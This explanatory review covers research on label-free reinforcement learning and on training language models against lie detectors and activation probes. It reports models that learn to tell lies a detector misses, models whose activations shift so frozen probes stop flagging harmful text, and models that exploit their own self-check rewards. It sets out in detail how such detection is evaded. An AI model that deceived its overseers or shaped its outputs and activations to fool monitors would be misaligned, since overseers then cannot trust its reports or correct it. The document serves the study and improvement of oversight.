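If training only sharpened the answers to each question separately, a model trained on majority votes would end up right on every question where its initial majority was right and wrong on the rest. Its average accuracy would usually rise. So if a model collapses on nearly all questions, training on some of them must have changed its answers to others. In an experiment in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026), a model trained on 64 multiple-choice questions settled on the same letter for most of them. Giving the same letter regardless of the question produces perfect agreement.

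The number of training problems also affects whether the model collapses. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps, the model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They think a small set leads to local changes, since the model trained on 32 problems moved about half as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 512.

Training on one question can also improve a model's answers to others. On the 30 AIME problems, majority-vote training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy to 68.1%, compared with the 50.8% that the untrained model reached by voting among 1,024 answers. Sharpening alone could not have raised accuracy above that 50.8%. The difference is about five problems, and the model was trained on the same 30 problems it was tested on, though without their answers. Still, the result suggests that the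 model learned to solve problems on which its vote had been wrong.

Training on majority answers can improve accuracy even when those answers are wrong. In another run, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all of them, yet accuracy on two competitions had improved. The votes contained hardly any correct answers to learn from, so the gain probably came from something more general, such as giving answers in the required format. The researchers cite earlier work that explains early gains in label-free training this way.

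### Exploration and the wrong majority

Hwang and Hwang prove that rewarding the model for trying other answers cannot correct a wrong majority if the method treats all answers alike. Suppose a correct answer has a 40% share and a wrong one has 50%. To overtake the wrong answer, the correct one must first reach an equal share. A method that ignores which answer is correct would then change both shares in the same way, so they would remain equal. The same reasoning applied backwards in time implies that they were equal from the start, which contradicts the initial shares. The proof concerns the average course of training on a single question, so lucky votes and effects between questions can still change which answer leads.

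Exploration can, however, keep the correct answer from disappearing. Hwang and Hwang tested a bonus for rare answers, $-c\log(N_a/G)$, where $N_a$ of the $G$ responses in a group give answer $a$. If seven of eight responses agree, each of the seven receives $1+c\log(8/7)$, where the 1 is the reward for matching the majority, and the eighth receives $c\log 8$. The rare answer earns more when $c\log 7>1$, or $c>0.514$, whether or not it is correct.

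They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, chosen so that the initial majority was wrong on half. After 200 steps without the bonus, the model gave one answer at least 95% of the time on 66% to 79% of the tracked problems. With the bonus at $c=0.6$, it did so on at most 2%. The same bonus failed when they added it after GRPO had divided by the standard deviation. In a group that splits seven to one, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the division triples the majority's advantage, and a bonus added afterward must be three times as large to have the same effect.

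| | Before training | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy of one answer (pass@1) | 0.354 | 0.481 | 0.365 |
| Problems with a correct answer among 32 (pass@32) | not given | 0.561 | 0.710 |
| Accuracy when a second model picks from 32 | 0.603 | 0.526 | 0.569 |

The two questions from the worked example show why pass@1 and pass@32 moved in opposite directions. A collapsed model always gets one question right and the other wrong, so both measures are 50%. A model that keeps its original answer shares has a pass@1 of 45%, but 32 attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer to each question, so its pass@32 is nearly 100%. With the bonus, the model kept correct minority answers but lost the pass@1 gain from concentrating on correct majority answers.

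Whether that is a good trade depends on how the answers are used. A user who sees only one answer is better off without the bonus. The extra variety is useful if a second model can recognise good solutions, but here the best result came from the untrained model. These results come from one small model on problems chosen to be difficult for voting, so the effect sizes may not generalise.

### Confident mistakes under a correctness reward

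A model's confidence can become uninformative even when training does not reward it. In *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), Chen, Shen and colleagues followed models rewarded only for correct answers. They looked at "critical" tokens, the 5–10% of each response where the model had been relatively uncertain and training had noticeably changed the probabilities.

The average entropy at these tokens began at about 1.6 for both right and wrong attempts. It fell in both groups, but faster and further in the wrong attempts. By the end, the model was more confident at these tokens when it was wrong, so a developer who treated low entropy there as a sign of reliability would have trusted the wrong attempts more.

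Chen and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a reward based only on success or failure gives a model no direct incentive to be less confident in its mistakes. Part of the difference may also arise because, as a model improves, more of its remaining errors come from problems it consistently gets wrong, and it may have been more confident about those all along. Following the same problems throughout training would help separate the two explanations.

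Their remedy keeps the correctness reward and adds a penalty for low entropy at the critical tokens of wrong attempts. It also rewards correct responses whose reasoning makes the final answer more predictable. With both additions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 55.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for ordinary GRPO. The baseline figure came from other papers, so differences in setup may explain some of the gap.

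### Telling improvement from agreement

Label-free rewards are most useful when the model's common answers are already mostly right and training is short or uses few questions. They can also work on tasks whose solutions are easier to check than to find. He and colleagues trained models on arithmetic puzzles, using each model's judgement of its own solutions as the reward. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, as the model exploited its own checker, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. This worked for the 1.7-billion-parameter base model with only one of two checking prompts.

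To see whether a model is improving, He and colleagues compare its majority-vote reward with three measurements that need correct answers. *Label accuracy* is the share of questions on which the majority answer is correct. *Ground-truth reward* is the share of responses that are correct. *Reward accuracy* is the share of responses that get the same reward from the majority vote as they would from an answer key.

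In the example with the wrong majority, the reward starts at 50% and the ground-truth reward at 40%. Reward accuracy starts at 10%, because only the scattered mistakes correctly receive no reward. As the reward approaches 100%, the other two fall to zero. Label accuracy is zero throughout, so checking it would have revealed the problem before training began.

Reward accuracy can be high for a while even when the vote is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time, its most common wrong answer 20% of the time and various other wrong answers the remaining 70%, the reward correctly penalises that 70%. *CoRE* (2026) points out that these penalties preserve part of the training signal. They become rarer as the model converges on its most common wrong answer, so a single early measurement of reward accuracy does little to predict how the run will end.

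Once a model's sampled answers agree on every question, agreement is as useless a diagnostic as a constant confidence score. Measuring pass@32 on a few labelled questions outside the training set would show whether the model still produces any correct answers.

Some warning signs need no labels. Response length shows when a model's answers are getting shorter, and a sharp increase can point to repetition. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the rate at which answers flip during training to detect, early enough to intervene, the period when the correct answer is still present but in the minority. He and colleagues also propose measuring the number of training steps before a model's reward accuracy drops below 1%, which predicted how much seven models gained from ordinary training with correct answers. They describe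 this test as label-free, but calculating reward accuracy requires an answer key.

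## Lie detectors used to label training data

Unlike rewards for confidence and agreement, a lie detector needs some labels from people, but it can reduce the number of responses that experts have to label. Experts judge a sample of responses, and the developer trains a detector on their judgements, then uses it to choose which of the remaining responses an expert should check. Cheaper reviewers label the rest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether a model trained on such labels becomes honest or learns to tell lies that the detector misses.

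Labeling training data with a lie detector can save developers a lot of expert time. In one of Cundy and Gleave's calculations, 10% of 120,000 responses are lies, and a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of the truthful responses. Training the detector and checking everything it flags takes about 18,000 expert labels. Using the same number of labels to check random responses would catch only 15% of the lies.

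### The data and the labels

Their dataset, DolusChat, contains 65,000 simulated conversations written by frontier language models. In each one, an AI assistant has a list of background facts, including one it has a motive to hide, and a user asks a question that bears on that fact. For example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. Every conversation comes with one truthful response and one lie.

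The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the conversations to fit the probe and choose its threshold, another 5% for the final tests, and the remaining 58,500 for training. The probe separated lies from truthful responses very well, with an AUROC of 0.993.

No people labelled the training data. Instead, each response received a number: 2 for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The 2 represents a cheap reviewer who prefers a plausible lie to the truth, and the −1 represents an expert who sees through it. For each pair, a random draw then decided which response to mark as better, with

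$$P(\text{lie preferred})=\frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}+e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}.$$

A missed lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie beats it 12% of the time. The paper gives 5% for detected lies, but under the formula that would require a gap of 3 between the two numbers, and the gap here is 2. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) repeats the experiment with the same numbers and gives 12%.

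Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, which gave them a reference model for the KL penalty. They then trained it further with either GRPO, using a reward model fitted to the labelled pairs, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without generating new responses. The detector affected training only through the labels and was not part of the loss or reward.

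### When lying pays

If the detector catches a share $t$ of all lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

$$t\cdot(-1)+(1-t)\cdot 2=2-3t.$$

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so lying earns a higher average reward only if $t$ is below 1/3. With an 80% detector, lying earns −0.4 on average. The threshold for the labels is similar. The lie is labelled as the better response in a fraction $0.73-0.61t$ of the pairs, which is more than half only if $t$ is below about 0.38.

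Under GRPO, however, lying became dominant at much higher detection rates. When the rate was below about 70% to 75%, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their responses. An appendix to the paper puts the threshold nearer 60%, so it is only approximate. Even at 60%, indiscriminate lying earns an average reward of just 0.2.

The calculation goes wrong because a model can favor some kinds of lie over others. Suppose the detector catches 90% of one kind of lie and 10% of another, and three quarters of the lies in the data are of the easily caught kind. The detector then catches 70% of lies overall, and the average reward for a lie is −0.1. But the easily caught lies earn an average of −0.7 and the others earn 1.7, well above the reward for telling the truth. If one of the eight responses that GRPO samples for a question is a lie of the kind the detector usually misses, it will tend to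 score highest, so the model will learn to tell more lies like it. As the mix of lies changes, the detection rate on the model's own lies falls from 70%, which was correct for the original mix, towards 10%.

### What the models learned

Cundy and Gleave examined three trained models on 100 test questions each. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled which responses were lies, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 91 of 100 cases.

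| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Pairs in which the labels favour the lie | Lies after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The third column comes from the formula above. The original model lied in 22% of its responses before this training, so two of the three models became somewhat more honest. The GRPO model with the 57% detector ended up lying in almost every response, even though 62% of its training labels favoured the truth.

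A developer trying to avoid false alarms could easily end up with a detector that misses many lies. At a threshold that flagged one truthful response in a thousand, the detector caught about 68% of lies, close to the rate at which lying became the dominant behavior. Flagging one truthful response in a hundred raised that to 91%. On 58,500 truthful responses, that change would increase false alarms from about 59 to 585.

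### Detector accuracy, exploration and the KL penalty

A more sensitive detector helps partly because it leaves the reward model fewer missed lies to learn from. A 57% detector misses about 25,000 of the 58,500 lies in the training data, while a 95% detector misses about 2,900. To see how much this matters, Cundy and Gleave trained a second kind of reward model directly on the assigned numbers. It identified about 55% of missed lies as missed when the detection rate was 70%, about 35% at 88%, and almost none close to 100%. This reward model had more information than the ordinary one and made evasion easier, so GRPO now needed a detection rate of about 75% to produce honest models.

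They doubt that this is the whole explanation. When the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the reward model became only moderately better at recognising missed lies, but the share of lies after training jumped from about 25% to 90%. Such a jump is less surprising if the result depends on whether the reward model scores missed lies above or below the truth. A reward model that can't tell missed lies from detected ones has to give every lie the average score of the two groups, which is below the truth's score if the detector catches more than about 38% of lies. A reward model that can tell them apart will score missed lies above the truth, however rare they are. As the reward model gets better at distinguishing them, its score for missed lies at some point overtakes its score for the truth, and reinforcement learning starts pushing towards lying instead of away from it.

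DPO never produced the jump. Its lie rate rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to exploration. GRPO samples several responses to each question and compares their scores. DPO trains on one fixed pair per question, which makes it hard for the model to learn which features of a lie helped it escape detection. The model seems to learn mainly how often the labels favour lies in general. This explanation is plausible, but GRPO and DPO also differ in that only GRPO uses a separate reward model. The evidence for the other two factors is more direct because the experimenters changed one setting at a time.

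The KL penalty mattered most near the turning point. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, models trained with a penalty strength $\beta$ below 0.05 told undetected lies in about 90% of responses, and the lie rate fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. With a detector that caught 91%, $\beta$ made much less difference, and for DPO it made no significant difference. Cundy and Gleave conclude that with the 68% detector, the penalty kept the model truthful by holding it close to a mostly honest reference model. With the 91% detector, the reward model had probably not learned to favour the few lies the detector missed, so the trained model had little incentive to lie even when the penalty was weak.

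The idealised calculation used for majority voting also gives a rough estimate of the effect here. Training multiplies the odds of a missed lie against the truth by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is how much higher the reward model scores the lie. Suppose $g$ is 0.2 and the reference model tells such a lie in one response out of ten. The trained model would lie about 15% of the time with $\beta=0.4$, about 45% with $\beta=0.1$, and about 86% with $\beta=0.05$. If $g$ is negative, a weaker penalty makes the model more honest. A strong KL penalty is therefore useful when the reward model scores missed lies above the truth and the reference model seldom tells them, but it can't do much if the reference model already lies often.

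### The detector's scores after training

The model trained with the 95% detector gave responses that scored very much like the truthful responses in the dataset. Only 8% of the model's responses were lies, so the low scores were mostly accurate.

Almost all responses from the model trained with the 57% detector scored below the threshold used for labelling, but many still scored far higher than truthful responses normally do. The labels recorded only whether a lie scored above or below the threshold, so training rewarded a lie just below it as much as one that looked perfectly honest, and did not push scores all the way down. A developer who lowered the threshold after training could therefore still find many of the lies, but would also get more false alarms.

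How many truthful responses a lower threshold wrongly flags depends on how honest the model is. The DPO model's scores were elevated too, but 85% of its responses were truthful, so a lower threshold would have flagged many of those. Lowering the threshold also works only as long as the new threshold isn't used to label training data. If the developer relabelled the data with it and trained again, lies that scored just below it would earn the higher reward.

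In these experiments, a response could go unflagged for a reason other than honesty. The detector scored each response using the original model's activations, which training didn't change, so the model could lower its scores only by changing what it wrote. Hollinsworth and colleagues also refitted a probe to the trained models' own activations, and the rate of undetected lies was the same within the margin of error. However, the refitted probe still learned from the lies in DolusChat, so it may have missed the trained models' new lies for the same reason the original probe did.

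### A larger replication

Cundy and Gleave used a single dataset, DolusChat, with simulated reviewers and, for GRPO, models of at most 8 billion parameters. Meta had already trained those models to be honest, and a different starting point might have given different results. DolusChat doesn't measure whether a response is useful, though judging usefulness is the main reason to employ cheap reviewers.

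Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes, training Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion, using a close relative of GRPO. This replication is by largely the same group, including both original researchers, and it keeps DolusChat and the simulated reviewers. As in the first study, detectors with high true positive rates led to mostly honest models and weaker ones led to more lying, but the change was more gradual. With a 99% detector, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

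That trend is encouraging, because Cundy and Gleave had worried that larger reward models would need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. At detection rates up to 80%, larger reward models did prefer missed lies more strongly. But larger language models also lied less before training. The smallest lied in around 80% of their responses and the largest in under 20%. A statistical analysis found that the reference model's honesty and the reward model's preference mattered about equally in most settings. Some of the improvement with size therefore has little to do with the detector. The 405-billion-parameter result also comes from a single run.

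The replication's evidence on the KL penalty is less clear. Most of its runs adjusted $\beta$ continually so that every model moved the same distance from its reference. When Hollinsworth and colleagues fixed $\beta$ instead, the models moved by quite different distances, yet the rates of undetected lies barely changed. This suggests that moderate differences in the KL divergence may not matter much, but it doesn't contradict the earlier finding, which came from a much wider range of penalties. The replication did not test DPO, so the evidence on exploration comes only from the first study.

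They also found that the original measurements had missed some lies. When they gave GPT-4o new instructions that counted misleading omissions more strictly, the share of responses it classed as lies rose from 57.5% to 74.0% for a model trained with a 70% detector. A person who labelled the 33 disputed responses without seeing either verdict agreed with the new one on 28. For the untrained model, the share rose only from 23.5% to 30.0%. GPT-4o had no part in training, yet under the old instructions it too missed more lies after the model had learned to get past the detector. The 8% and 15% in the table above may be too low for the same reason.

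A variant without the experts gives every flagged response −1, even if it is truthful. Truthful responses therefore receive an average reward of $1-2f$, where $f$ is the false positive rate. In the first study, one model trained this way with a 95% detector lied much more than expected. Hollinsworth and colleagues saw no such increase, even with a detector that flagged half of all truthful responses. Their result is consistent with the average rewards, which were about 0 for truthful responses and about −0.97 for lies at a 99% true positive rate.

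### Lies outside the detector's training data

All these detection rates depend on the lies in training resembling the ones the detector learned from. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that detectors fitted to other datasets could still catch most lies in DolusChat, but often with many more false alarms. For the Qwen models, catching 90% of lies meant flagging more than 30% of truthful responses. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the language models they fine-tuned to recognise lies barely did better than models simply instructed to look for lies.

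The detector did worst on uninstructed lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually had to instruct the models to deceive to collect lies in the models' own words, but a small share of the lies came without any instruction. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter one. Many of the spontaneous lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did, so mislabeling may explain part of the failure. But if a detector really catches only 9% of a model's spontaneous lies, $2-3t$ is 1.73, and lying is the better strategy even if the model never searches for the detector's weak spots.

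## Probes of internal activations as losses and rewards

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a model could lower the lie detector's scores only by changing what it wrote. Other researchers run a probe on the model they are training and use the probe's score directly in the loss or reward. The model can then also improve the score by changing its activations while writing the same text. Whether training pushes the model to do this depends on how the researchers connect the probe to the loss or reward.

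### Two terms in the gradient

Let $s_\theta(y)$ be a probe's score for output $y$, computed from the activations of a model with parameters $\theta$. The average score over the model's own outputs is $J(\theta)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,s_\theta(y)$. The parameters appear in both factors, so the product rule gives

$$\nabla J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]}_{\text{changes which outputs are likely}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla s_\theta(y)]}_{\text{changes the reading for a given output}}.$$

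Suppose a model lies in half of its responses, and a probe gives lies a score of 0.9 and honest responses 0.1. The average score is 0.5. It falls to 0.1 if the model stops lying, but also if the model goes on lying and its activations shift so that the probe gives lies a score of 0.1. The first term of the gradient pushes towards fewer lies, and the second towards lower scores for the same lies.

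Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use this decomposition to compare training methods:

| Use of the probe | Pressure on outputs | Pressure on readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score in the loss, for given text | No | Yes |
| Score as a reward, read from the current model | Yes | Ignored |
| Score as a reward, read from a frozen copy | Yes | Zero |

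When the probe's score is part of the loss, the gradient flows through the activations into the model's parameters. An ordinary policy gradient treats each score as a fixed number and so omits the second term, but the score still depends on the model's parameters, and an update made for another reason can change it. If a frozen copy of the original model reads the text and supplies the activations, the score for a given text stays the same throughout training, and the second term is exactly zero.

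A frozen copy is different from a frozen probe, which may read the activations of a model that is still changing.

Removing the second term leaves two problems. The first term still raises the probability of any output with a good score, including outputs that mislead the probe. The trained model's activations can also drift as it learns, so a probe that gave sound rewards on the frozen copy may give wrong readings on the trained model. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found, contrary to earlier work, that readings drifted even under an ordinary reward penalty, so leaving out the second term doesn't guarantee stable readings.

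### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen tested what happens with a probe in the loss. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, began with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which never had refusal training, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal behaviour removed. They fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign responses from the BeaverTails dataset. At each of up to 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the probes scored the activations for every token of its answers. The loss was

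$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\,1+z_k(h_t)\big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens, $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $z_k$ is the score of probe $k$, positive for harmful text. A probe's penalty disappears once its score is −1 or lower. The KL term keeps the model close to the original on ordinary instructions. Some runs used a single linear probe. Others used 16 probes on non-linear features of the activations and counted a token as harmful if any of them fired.

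This loss contains only the second term, since it differentiates through the activations but not through the choice of words. Fel and colleagues describe the method as using both terms, but the published loss has no policy gradient. The loss can still change behaviour, because later layers use the same activations to choose the next word.

With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero but the models remained harmful. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much harmful help a response gives, stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and benign text had shifted in the same direction, leaving both on the benign side of the probe's boundary. For example, suppose harmful tokens score 2 and benign ones −2. Subtracting 4 from every score gives −2 and −6, so all the penalties vanish and the probe flags nothing. The gap between the two groups and the AUROC stay the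 same, so a developer could restore this detector just by moving its threshold.

In other runs, Libon and colleagues refitted the probes after every model update. They passed the same labelled responses through the updated model, then either continued training the old probe or trained a new one from scratch. Refitting probably worked because a shift that affects harmful and benign text equally also moves the refitted boundary, so it doesn't help the model evade the probe. The table shows average StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests from a separate test set, ClearHarm.

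| | Mistral, 1 probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, 1 probe | Llama, 16 probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Refitted, continuing from the old weights | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Each run's results come from the checkpoint that was least harmful on a different set of prompts, among those that kept at least 95% of the original performance on three standard benchmarks. The difference between frozen and refitted probes is large for both models. Neither way of refitting is consistently better than the other.

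Fel and colleagues saw something similar in an image classifier. In their training images, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. A penalty discouraged the model from relying on the direction in its activations that represented the background. When the penalty used a fixed direction, the model shifted the background information to a different one. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps let the penalty track these shifts, and accuracy on the worst group of test images rose from about 85% to 95%.

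Libon and colleagues trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B to be more honest, using continuously refitted probes that had learned from examples of instructed lying. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a plain question with its answer under pressure. One prompt was a request for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model's response included invented whistleblowers and suppressed records, while a trained model's response included the objection that the fossil evidence is overwhelming. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe, 70% with 16 non-linear probes and 75% with a set of linear probes.

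These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each checkpoint by its score on the same 100 prompts. The standard error of each score is about five percentage points, so selection alone probably can't explain the larger gains. The comparison between frozen and refitted probes covers only harmfulness.

### What a fresh probe can still read

After training, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes, which could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty in the models trained with continuously refitted probes. For harmfulness, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90 in these models, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99.

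Even if probes can still detect a property, the model's behaviour may not have improved. The models trained against frozen probes were still harmful, and fresh probes detected harmfulness in them just as well, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90. The main test also had the trained model process responses from existing datasets, whereas a developer would mostly want to monitor responses the model wrote itself.

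How well probes detected dishonesty also depended on the kind of dishonesty. On MASK, the benchmark on which honesty had improved, a probe fitted to instructed lies was a mediocre monitor, with an AUROC of 0.73 before training and between 0.69 and 0.72 afterwards.

A fresh linear probe can also miss information that the activations still contain. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, a method that removes the difference between the average activations for land and water backgrounds, at one layer of their image classifier. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of 0.59, but a non-linear one still exceeded 0.98. Information about the background remained in how the activations varied together, and linear probes could read it again two layers later.

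### A recipe instead of a bomb

In one of Libon and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a tutorial on making a bomb. Before training against refitted probes, the Llama model with its refusals removed starts to comply. After training, its response defines a "bomb" in cooking as an especially tasty dish and gives a recipe for chicken fajitas. The recipe is harmless, but the response could mean either that the model avoids giving dangerous help or that it no longer interprets the request correctly.

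A fresh probe offers a little evidence that the dangerous meaning survives. It gave a similar response, also a recipe, a low harmfulness score overall but scored the word "bomb" highest. The probe may only be reacting to the word, though. Asking the trained model whether the original request was dangerous would be a more direct test.

The trained models don't seem to misunderstand requests in general. They kept most of their performance on standard tasks, and they refused at most 6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive refusal. But XSTest measures refusals, and these models rarely refuse explicitly, so it might not detect a model that answers the wrong question.

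Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the responses to harmful prompts at the selected checkpoints. The models instead changed the subject, offered empty templates or produced broken text. Broken text made up a large share of responses, particularly from Mistral, so some of the fall in Mistral's harmfulness score came from a loss of coherence. When a user asked how to manipulate someone into suicide, the model called this a wonderful topic and then gave advice on supporting a person in distress. The probe loss penalises activations that look harmful but doesn't specify what a good response would be. By contrast, answers remained coherent and relevant after the honesty training.

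The new behaviour was robust to some attacks. When the researchers forced responses to begin as if the model had agreed to help, the Llama model trained with 16 continuously refitted probes scored 0.07 for harmfulness, compared with 0.59 for the original Llama with its normal refusal training. Removing the activation directions that produce refusals raised the original Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained with continuously refitted probes by at most 0.07.

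Further training easily undid the improvement. After fine-tuning on 400 benign conversations, the model trained with 16 probes went from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama stayed at about 0.12. Libon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that ordinary fine-tuning overrides the small set of weight changes that made the model safer. The model seems most likely to have kept the dangerous knowledge and learned a fragile tendency to steer its answers away from it.

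Fel and colleagues repeated the harmlessness experiment with reinforcement learning. Their probe used the difference between the average activations for harmful and benign text, with activations computed by a frozen copy of the model. At matched performance on ordinary tasks, the resulting models were less harmful than those trained against continuously refitted probes, and their harmfulness was easier to monitor. Using a frozen copy removed the pressure on the models to change their activations, but they could still overproduce the kind of text that scored well. In long runs, they began to moralise or repeat refusals.

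### Toxicity and a surprising text classifier

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compares two uses of a probe in Gemma-3-1B, a small open model without alignment training. The model responded to toxic online comments, and a RoBERTa-based classifier rated its responses. Wehner and Fritz fitted probes to predict which responses the classifier would label toxic.

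The first experiment used the probes to label preference data for DPO. The original model wrote five responses to each comment, and the ones with the lowest and highest probe scores became the preferred and rejected responses. No gradient ran through the probe. For comparison, the text classifier chose the pairs instead. The second experiment fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added a frozen probe's score to the loss, so the gradient could change the probe's readings directly.

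| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

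The held-out probes had learned from other data, and the retrained ones from the finished model's activations.

Before DPO, 23% of responses were toxic. Training with the classifier reduced this to 11%, and training with the probes reduced it to 14% or 15%. The same classifier measured the toxicity of the finished models, which gave an advantage to the model trained on its judgements. With only 100 test prompts, a difference of three or four responses could easily be due to chance.

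Surprisingly, toxicity became harder to detect from the model's activations after training with the text classifier, which doesn't use them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with probe labels helps preserve the features that the probes read. But DPO receives only texts and labels in both cases, so any real difference must come from which responses the probe and the classifier selected.

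The difference may also be noise. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with a single random seed and warn that their measurements fluctuated a lot. If they calculated the AUROC on the same 100 responses, only about 11 of the classifier-trained model's responses were toxic, and a value of 0.77 would have a standard error of almost 0.09. Oddly, the retrained probes also did worse than the held-out ones, even though they had the advantage of learning from the finished model. They may have had too few toxic responses to learn from.

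The fine-tuning results fit the two-term derivation, but only weakly. With one probe in the loss, that probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, while a retrained probe reached 0.973. This pattern is consistent with a small change in the readings. The penalty hardly changed behaviour, with 35 toxic responses out of 100 instead of 38. In a separate series with ten probes, penalty weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 gave toxicity rates of 37%, 36%, 32% and 34%, so a much stronger penalty had little clear benefit.

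### Hallucination rewards from a frozen copy

Checking facts takes a lot of resources, so a probe is an attractive source of rewards for factual accuracy. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model, to correct its own hallucinations. Like Fel and colleagues, they work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods. Goodfire presents the study as the first demonstration of its plan to use such methods to guide training, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

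Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, labelled the factual claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or hallucinated. Prasad and colleagues then fitted one probe to find the claims and another to detect the hallucinated ones. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate exchange. Two further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the reward was their scores multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma.

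In the full system, the number of hallucinations fell by 58%. For every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, the reduction had three parts:

- About 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer false claims, even without any help from the probes.
- About 35 disappeared because the system inserted corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it. An early correction can prevent later claims that build on the same mistake.
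- About 12.5, on balance, disappeared through direct corrections and retractions of individual claims. The paper rounds this to 13, while the company's post about the work, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, gives the more exact figure.

The full system also generated 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to choose among them. Monitoring and inserted corrections, without reinforcement learning, reduced the original model's hallucinations by about 31%. Training and the extra sampling together therefore account for roughly 27 points of the 58-point reduction, and only 10 points come from a change in what the model writes unaided.

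That change looks like a real but modest improvement. The reward applied only to retractions and corrections, yet the model's ordinary answers became more accurate. Those answers still contained about 63 factual claims on average, so the model didn't become more accurate by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

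The monitoring probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. Gemini's judgements served both as labels for the probes and as the final test. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of false claim, the model could learn to make such claims and the test would miss them. Prasad and colleagues checked many judgements by hand, which reduces this risk.

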